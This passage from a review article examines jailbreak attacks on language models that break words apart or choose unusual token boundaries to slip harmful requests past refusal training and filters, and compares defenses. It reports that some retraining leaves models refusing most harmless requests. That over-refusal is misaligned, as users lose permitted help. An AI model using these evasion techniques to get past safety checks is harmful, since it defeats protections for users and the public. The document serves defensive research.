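where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w is a list of weights that turns the representation into an output. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The two matrices cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to x must then affect both equally.

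Now suppose an attacker adds a change δ directly to the representation. The first network's output shifts by w · δ, but the second's shifts by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the attack that is strongest on the first network has, on average, this fraction of its effect on the second:

Average size of the effect ≈ √(2 / (πH))

With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, that is about 1.2 percent. The effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so the calculation illustrates the principle but does not predict transfer rates.

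Soft prompts are learned lists of numbers that go in front of a request in place of real tokens. In tests on eight language models, soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on the others. They did work across 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Gupta and colleagues made by fine-tuning it on three datasets. The cosine similarity between representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was above 0.9 between these versions but below 0.05 between independently developed models.

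Text attacks transferred more widely but very unevenly. Gupta and colleagues fitted added text to two vision-language models at a time and tested it on 14 others. A single attack's success rate could range from 0 to 100 percent across those models. Some results suggested that attacks transferred better between models built on the same language model.

Token sequences don't fit neatly into either category, and Gupta and colleagues did not test noncanonical ones. A token sequence is a shared input, like text, for models with the same vocabulary, but it is meaningless for any other model. If Gupta and colleagues are right, an adversarial tokenization should transfer best between fine-tuned versions of one open model, which usually keep the original tokenizer and have similar representations. The tokenizations that got past Llama Guard after a search on Llama 3 are consistent with this, but they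 are only indirect evidence because a filter and a chat model do different jobs.

### Larger models

Most of the models in the two main studies have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than a typical flagship model. The only large model is Qwen-2.5-72B, which Li and colleagues included in their comparison of edits to safety-related and neutral words. The table compares it with the 7-billion-parameter version, where a success is any response without refusal keywords.

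| Tries per request | Safety word, 7B | Safety word, 72B | Neutral word, 7B | Neutral word, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 28.0% | 17.7% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| 50 | 39.3% | 25.3% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 47.0% | 30.4% | 25.0% | 12.1% |

The two models are nearly equal on the first try, but the larger one holds up better with more tries. At 200 tries, the difference for safety-related words is about 17 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger model also did better when the edits affected neutral words, which suggests that its refusals are more stable in general rather than that it is specifically better at reading broken safety-related words.

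Part of the difference arises because the percentages seem to leave out requests that a model answered without an attack. The larger model probably answered more of these, about 42 of 200 compared with 32 for the smaller model. Adding those requests to the successes for safety-related words gives 56 percent for the smaller model and 45 percent for the larger, a difference of about 11 points.

Comparing one small model with one large model can't establish that size is the cause, and Li and colleagues describe their test as underpowered for this purpose. The two versions may also have had different safety training. Models of the same size differ even more. At 200 tries, edits to safety-related words succeeded more than twice as often on Gemma-3-4B as on Qwen-3-4B, whose rate was close to that of the 72-billion-parameter model, which is 18 times larger. A model's generation and training seem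 to matter at least as much as its size.

### Models that reason before answering

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and can repair a broken word as they do so. A model that reads "gard en" can write that the user probably means "garden". It would normally write that word in its canonical tokens, [gar, den], and can then use those tokens as well as the fragments to decide whether to refuse. If refusal depends on familiar tokens, this should help restore it.

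Li and colleagues tested Qwen-3-4B on 200 altered requests with its reasoning switched off and on. With reasoning on, the attack success rate fell from 5.5 to 1.5 percent (11 requests to 3). If reasoning made no difference and the two sets of results were independent, a gap this large would occur about one time in twenty. The 4-point drop is well under the 10 points that Li and colleagues treat as the minimum for a reliable difference. Few attacks succeeded even without reasoning, so the rate had little room to fall.

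Li and colleagues examined 154 of these reasoning chains and found that 99 percent of the refusals included explicit reasoning about safety. In their examples, the model spelled out the broken words correctly, identified the request as harmful and then refused. With reasoning off, it treated similar requests as typing errors and in one case partly answered. This fits the proposed mechanism, although a written explanation does not prove what caused a refusal.

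When two models without built-in reasoning were told to analyze each request first, Mistral's refusals on 50 altered requests rose from 36 to 62 percent, while Llama's fell from 70 to 64 percent. Llama's drop was only three requests and could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. An instruction to reason may help most when a model refuses too rarely to begin with. It may also be a poor substitute for training a model to reason, which neither model had received.

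If the result for Qwen-3 holds for larger models, systems that reason before answering should resist word fragmentation better than most of the small open models in these studies. Reasoning could also help against adversarial tokenization, because a model can restate a request in ordinary tokens whether the text contains misspellings or only unusual token boundaries. Geh and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so their results don't show whether it does.

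## Defenses and what they show about the cause

The leading explanation for both attacks is that safety training contains only ordinary text in ordinary tokens. If that explanation is sufficient, adding unusual tokens or broken words to the training should restore refusal of harmful requests without making models refuse harmless ones. Li and colleagues tested this prediction for word fragmentation. Most other defenses change the model's input rather than the model itself, so they can protect a system without showing why the model failed.

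### Restoring the canonical tokens

A service that accepts token IDs can convert them back to text and then run its own tokenizer, which erases the attacker's token boundaries. Geh and colleagues consider this a complete solution only if the conversion loses no information. It can lose information when two tokens decode to the same string. In Gemma 2, for example, IDs 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". Geh and colleagues count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

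Most of these pairs probably come from a few hundred tokens that contain incomplete characters. The letter "é" takes two bytes, and a token that holds only one of them is not valid text. As *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) explains, a decoder can fail on such bytes, drop them or put a replacement character in their place. If it replaces them, many different tokens look the same when decoded one at a time. A group of m identical-looking tokens produces this many pairs:

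Pairs = m(m − 1) / 2

The table shows the largest single group that fits within each published count.

| Model | Published pairs | Largest group that fits | Pairs from that group | Pairs left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 8,381 | 129 tokens | 8,256 | 125 |
| OLMo 2 | 121,995 | 494 tokens | 121,771 | 224 |
| Llama 3 | 309,862 | 787 tokens | 309,291 | 571 |

For Gemma 2, these numbers match what is known about the vocabulary. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Gemma's tokenizers include a token for each of the 256 bytes. Half of those bytes are never valid characters on their own, and together with the replacement character's own token they would make a group of exactly 129. The other 128 stand for basic characters such as "q". Most of these characters also have an ordinary token, which would account for the remaining 125 pairs.

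Llama 3 and OLMo 2 use byte-level BPE, in which every ordinary token is a different sequence of bytes. Two such tokens can decode to the same string only if the decoder alters invalid bytes, so nearly all of these models' pairs must consist of tokens containing incomplete characters. These tokens may form several groups, since some would decode to a space plus a replacement character. Even so, 787 tokens are only 0.6 percent of Llama 3's vocabulary.

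The duplicate IDs also don't let an attacker get around the defense, because the service's tokenizer outputs the canonical ID for "q" whichever one the attacker sends. An "é" split across two tokens is also preserved, as long as the decoder joins the bytes before converting them to text. Stray bytes that never form a character can still fragment a word by putting a replacement character in the middle of it, but an attacker could do the same by typing that symbol.

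The main drawback of retokenizing is that it stops customers from choosing their own tokens, which some have good reasons to do. For instance, Llama's arithmetic improved greatly when Zheng and colleagues regrouped the digits of large numbers, and retokenizing would undo that improvement.

Some papers use "re-tokenization" for nearly the opposite defense. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) uses it for BPE-dropout, randomly skipping a fifth of the BPE merges so that words break into smaller pieces. Geh and colleagues point out that such defenses were not designed for attacks on tokenization itself. Their results suggest that random splitting could even weaken refusal.

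Restoring canonical tokens does nothing against word fragmentation, because altered text such as "gard en" already reaches the model in its canonical tokens.

### Undoing changes to the spelling

Input normalization changes the text instead, for example by turning digits inside words back into letters. Li and colleagues measured how often normalization restored refusal on requests where an attack had changed the model's response from refusal to compliance. The table marks results based on three or fewer requests.

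| Model | Digits for letters | Changed capitals | Inserted spaces | Combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 77% | 75% | 0% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60% | 80% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 80% | 33% (3 or fewer) | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% (3 or fewer) | 100% | 0% (3 or fewer) | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 71% |

Normalization restored refusal in 60 to 100 percent of cases for substituted digits and changed capitals. For inserted spaces, it restored refusal in no cases on four of the five models and in 33 percent of cases on Gemma, which must be one request out of three.

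Simple rules can turn "gard3n" back into "garden", but they can't remove the space in "gard en" while keeping the one in "garden path", because that requires knowing which words exist and which are likely in context. They can also introduce errors. A normalizer that replaces every 3 with an "e" would turn "3 gardens" into "e gardens".

The results don't establish Li and colleagues' interpretation that refusal depends on tokenization and not on meaning. Successful normalization restores the original spelling as well as the original tokens, so either could explain why the defense works. The failure with inserted spaces doesn't settle the question either if the normalizer left the spaces in place.

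Their other evidence comes from SmoothLLM, the defense that takes a majority vote over altered copies of a request. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the average logit gap was 8.9 for copies the model refused and −0.5 for copies it answered, although all the copies had the same meaning. This evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the gap is meant to predict refusal. Sorting copies by whether the model refused them should therefore produce groups with different gaps, whatever the cause. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was smaller (9.6 versus 4.0), and even the answered copies leaned toward refusal on average.

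### Retraining on fragmented requests

Li and colleagues tested the missing-data explanation directly by training 55 versions of their five models with different methods, amounts of data and random seeds. SFT used example refusals, while DPO paired refusals with harmful answers that the model itself had given to altered requests.

Li and colleagues took the harmful training requests from PKU-SafeRLHF and AdvBench and reserved HarmBench for testing. In the fragmented training sets, they altered half of the harmful requests with the same kinds of edit that the attack uses. The table gives results for sets of 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful ones, so only about 250 examples were fragmented. ASR is the judged success rate of the best-of-200 attack. Over-refusal is the share of requests that the model refused out of 250 from XSTest, a public set of safe requests that superficially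 resemble harmful ones.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after DPO | ASR after SFT | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after DPO | Over-refusal after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 35.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 18.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% |
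| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 32.4% |

SFT nearly stopped the attack on Llama and Gemma, but both models then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. The result on Llama held across six variants with different seeds and learning rates, with ASR between 2.5 and 7 percent and over-refusal between 46 and 76 percent. Over-refusal rose with the number of training examples, from 8.4 percent at 200 to 23.6 percent at 500 and 66.8 percent at 1,000. The 200-example version came closest to a useful compromise, but its ASR of 29.5 percent is only 7.5 points below the original model's, less than the 10-point difference that Li and colleagues consider reliable.

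They state that SFT "closes" the ASR on three of the five families, including Mistral. The table does not support this for Mistral, where successes fell only from 70 to 61 of 200 requests while over-refusal nearly tripled. Only Llama and Gemma are clear cases. They also state that SFT beat DPO on all four models where they compared the two at this scale, but Mistral's ASR was lower after DPO.

DPO caused almost no over-refusal, but it did not reliably lower ASR. Li and colleagues repeated the Mistral training four times from a smaller pool of preference pairs and got ASRs of 20, 22, 25 and 37 percent. The average of 26 percent suggests that DPO helps Mistral somewhat, but one run did slightly worse than the model without DPO. Llama's original ASR was 37 percent. Three runs with a larger training set raised it to 40–42 percent, and three with a still larger set lowered it to 35–36.5 percent.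 Three runs on Qwen-2.5 averaged 12.7 percent, slightly worse than its original 8 percent.

DPO used a learning rate 40 times lower than SFT's, so it may have changed the models too little. Li and colleagues partly checked this on Llama by raising the rate up to twentyfold. Across rates and seeds, the ASR still ranged from 34 to 44.5 percent.

### Telling repair from general refusal

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. To distinguish such a model from one that has really been repaired, Li and colleagues propose a paired probe. They run their space-insertion test on 50 harmless XSTest requests as well as 50 harmful ones. Among the requests that initially leaned toward refusal, they compare the share that flip in each group.

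If retraining repairs only the weakness, fewer harmful requests should flip from refusal, while harmless ones should flip about as often as before. If both rates fall sharply, the model has become harder to move from refusal on any request. Li and colleagues call this "global collapse" when both rates fall by at least 30 percentage points. The table gives the rates before and after SFT on fragmented requests.

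| Model | Harmful requests flipped | Harmless requests flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% → 10.0% | 68.4% → 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% → 22.0% | 95.5% → 4.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100.0% → 6.0% | 100.0% → 13.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.8% → 36.0% | 76.9% → 44.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 78.7% → 55.1% | 63.6% → 66.7% |

Four of the five models show global collapse, although the evidence is weaker for Qwen-2.5 because its confidence intervals extend past the 30-point threshold. For Mistral, the published percentages suggest that 22 of the 50 harmless requests leaned toward refusal before SFT and all 50 did afterward. SFT therefore made Mistral's first words much more cautious, but it did not make the model much safer, since Mistral still gave harmful answers to 61 of 200 requests in the best-of-200 attack.

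Only Qwen-3 looks like a selective repair, and this result did not recur with another kind of edit. When the probe replaced letters with digits instead of inserting spaces, the flip rate fell by 23 points for harmful requests and 21 for harmless ones. The attack succeeded on 15 requests after SFT, compared with 17 before. Neither flip rate fell enough to count as a collapse in any DPO version, but Li and colleagues found no selective repair there either.

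Even without a collapse, the flip rate for harmful requests, taken alone, can make a less safe model look sturdier. The pilot models that Li and colleagues accidentally made less safe through training rarely refused harmful requests. Yet inserted spaces flipped only 25 to 55 percent of their leanings toward refusal, compared with 78 to 92 percent before that training.

Activation patching on the retrained models found no common internal change behind the collapse. In Gemma, copying the clean request's internal state into the first eight layers restored 54 points less of the logit gap than it had before SFT. Llama showed no clear change in those layers, even in a version with 56 percent over-refusal.

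Other training methods need the same check. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents one and tests it on requests with all their vowels removed, an extreme form of word fragmentation that turns "garden" into "grdn". The average ASR across five models fell from 3.5 to 0.1 percent, with the largest drop on Llama 3, from 9 percent to zero. These results are promising, but the drop has the same two possible explanations as the one on Llama-3.1, and the original rates were so low that the test could show little improvement.

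### Filters and reminders

Adding a separate filter worked better than retraining. Li and colleagues placed Llama Guard 3 8B in front of two of their models, and any input it labeled unsafe received a standard refusal.

| Model and defense | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defense | 37.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Guard 3 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-Reminder | 11.0% | 25.6% |
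| Mistral-7B, no defense | 35.0% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7B, Llama Guard 3 | 7.0% | 12.0% |

The filter removed most of the successes on both models, and the 0.8-point increase in over-refusal is only two of the 250 harmless requests. Its main drawback is that it requires running a second model as large as the first. The attack did not search for edits that would evade the filter, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. Safety classifiers can themselves also lose accuracy on noncanonical tokens.

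The filter, Llama Guard, labeled about 95 percent of 40,530 inputs unsafe. Nearly all of these inputs must have been altered harmful requests, since 200 requests with 200 variants each make 40,000. Llama Guard shares Llama 3's tokenizer, so broken words must still carry enough information for a model with that tokenizer to recognize most of the requests as harmful. Llama's failure to refuse them therefore can't simply be due to the tokenizer losing information. However, a classifier has an easier job because it only has to choose a label.

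Self-Reminder, which wraps the request in instructions to behave responsibly, lowered Llama's ASR almost as much as the filter did. It involves no training, so Llama could already refuse many fragmented requests when prompted to be careful. But with the reminder, Llama also refused more than three times as many harmless requests, so it seems to have become more cautious in general.

SmoothLLM's effect on the attack success rate depends on which requests one counts. It reduced over-refusal on four of the five models, probably because a majority vote cancels out occasional mistaken refusals, but increased it by 2.4 points on Llama. It also requires running the model on ten copies of each request.

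### Training with varied tokenizations

Another option is to train a model on many tokenizations of the same text. When Steger and colleagues tested this on questions about the letters in words, it greatly reduced the damage from a deliberate search for bad tokenizations.

Adding random token splits to the training questions made a Llama model more robust to random tokenizations. Without these splits, the model's accuracy dropped by 29.8 points on random tokenizations. One split for every ten tokens reduced the drop to 11.7 points, and one for every two tokens reduced it to 0.5. Accuracy on canonical tokens did not fall in either case.

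Protection against a deliberate search depended more on how the training tokenizations were chosen. The simplest method splits existing tokens in two. Starting from [gar, den], it can produce [g, ar, den] or [gar, d, en], but never [gard, en], because "gard" crosses the original boundary. An attacker could therefore still find sequences unlike any in the training data. Models trained on evenly sampled tokenizations, whose tokens can cross these boundaries, resisted the search better.

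Steger and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a change of tokens can affect a simplified one-layer model. If k is the token distance between two tokenizations of a text, the outputs can differ by at most

C × √k

where C depends on the model's weights. Quadrupling the distance doubles the limit. The formula does not by itself show that varied training helps, since training could make C larger or smaller. But when they compared the internal representations of common words in different tokenizations, these were closer together after varied training. If a retokenized harmful word also ended up closer to its usual representation, the model might be more likely to refuse. This is a plausible reason to expect a safety benefit, but their experiments covered only question answering.

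Training with BPE-dropout appears to reduce a model's normal performance only slightly. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) reports that a model trained this way was 1.40 percent worse than an ordinary one at its normal vocabulary setting. With the vocabulary restricted to 2,048 tokens, which forces text into smaller pieces, the dropout model did much better, needing 1.93 bits per byte of text compared with 2.37 for the ordinary model.

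At least one major developer has already used a limited form of this training. Zheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3's training randomly split some tokens that combine several punctuation marks. DeepSeek did this to fix a different problem and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without it. The splitting would probably do little for refusal, since harmful requests depend far more on words than on punctuation.

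No published work appears to test whether a chat model trained on varied tokenizations still refuses harmful requests when an attacker chooses the tokens. Such a test would also need to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests tokenized in the same ways.

### Whether missing training data is a sufficient explanation

Li and colleagues conclude that the missing fragmented examples are "necessary but not sufficient" for a repair. Their experiments don't show that they are necessary, because the same amount of SFT on unaltered requests changed Llama in nearly the same way as SFT on fragmented ones.

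| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | Over-refusal | Change in harmful flips | Change in harmless flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of harmful requests fragmented | 66.8% | −55 points | −68 points |
| No fragmented requests | 67.6% | −49 points | −55 points |

The differences between the two versions are well within the margins of error. Over-refusal on Qwen-2.5 was also nearly equal, at 32.4 percent with fragmented requests and 31.6 percent without. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from additional refusal training of any kind, with the fragments adding little. One Qwen-2.5 version that looked like a selective repair was trained only on unaltered text, although that result is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

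The experiments also don't rule out that better data would be enough. As described, the training data included fragmented harmful requests but no fragmented harmless requests with helpful answers, so a model could lower its training error by treating broken words as a sign of danger without learning what they mean. That shortcut can't explain all of the over-refusal, because XSTest uses ordinary spelling and unaltered training data had the same effect. But the missing examples are a serious gap in the test, especially with only about 250 fragmented examples.

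Li and colleagues suggest that their small adapters may have had too little capacity. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed, with a size setting of 16. But Steger and colleagues got their large gains with a LoRA setting of 8, so small adapters can teach a model to handle unusual tokens, at least on a narrow task. Separating harmful from harmless requests may be harder to learn than answering questions about letters.

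A fairer test would train the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, with words fragmented equally often in both. Fragmentation would then not predict whether the model should refuse. Training on a matched set without fragments would show how much the fragments contribute. If the fragmented set stopped the attack and the matched set did not, while over-refusal stayed low, a lack of fragmented examples in the training data would be enough to explain the attack.

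Present evidence suggests that missing training examples are probably not the whole cause. Zheng and colleagues found that chat models answer fluently in tokenizations that their instruction tuning never included, so a gap in the data does not always produce a gap in behavior. Llama also refused many more fragmented requests after just a reminder, and Qwen-3 seemed to do so when it reasoned first, though neither change added training examples. The models seem to have at least some ability to recognize these requests, but it seems too weakly connected to refusal. Missing examples may be one reason for the weak connection. Another may be that refusal relies on a signal that many kinds of disturbance can weaken, as the experiments with embedding noise suggest.

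All of this evidence on retraining concerns word fragmentation. Geh and colleagues proposed building safety into pre-training to address adversarial tokenization, but this remains untested.
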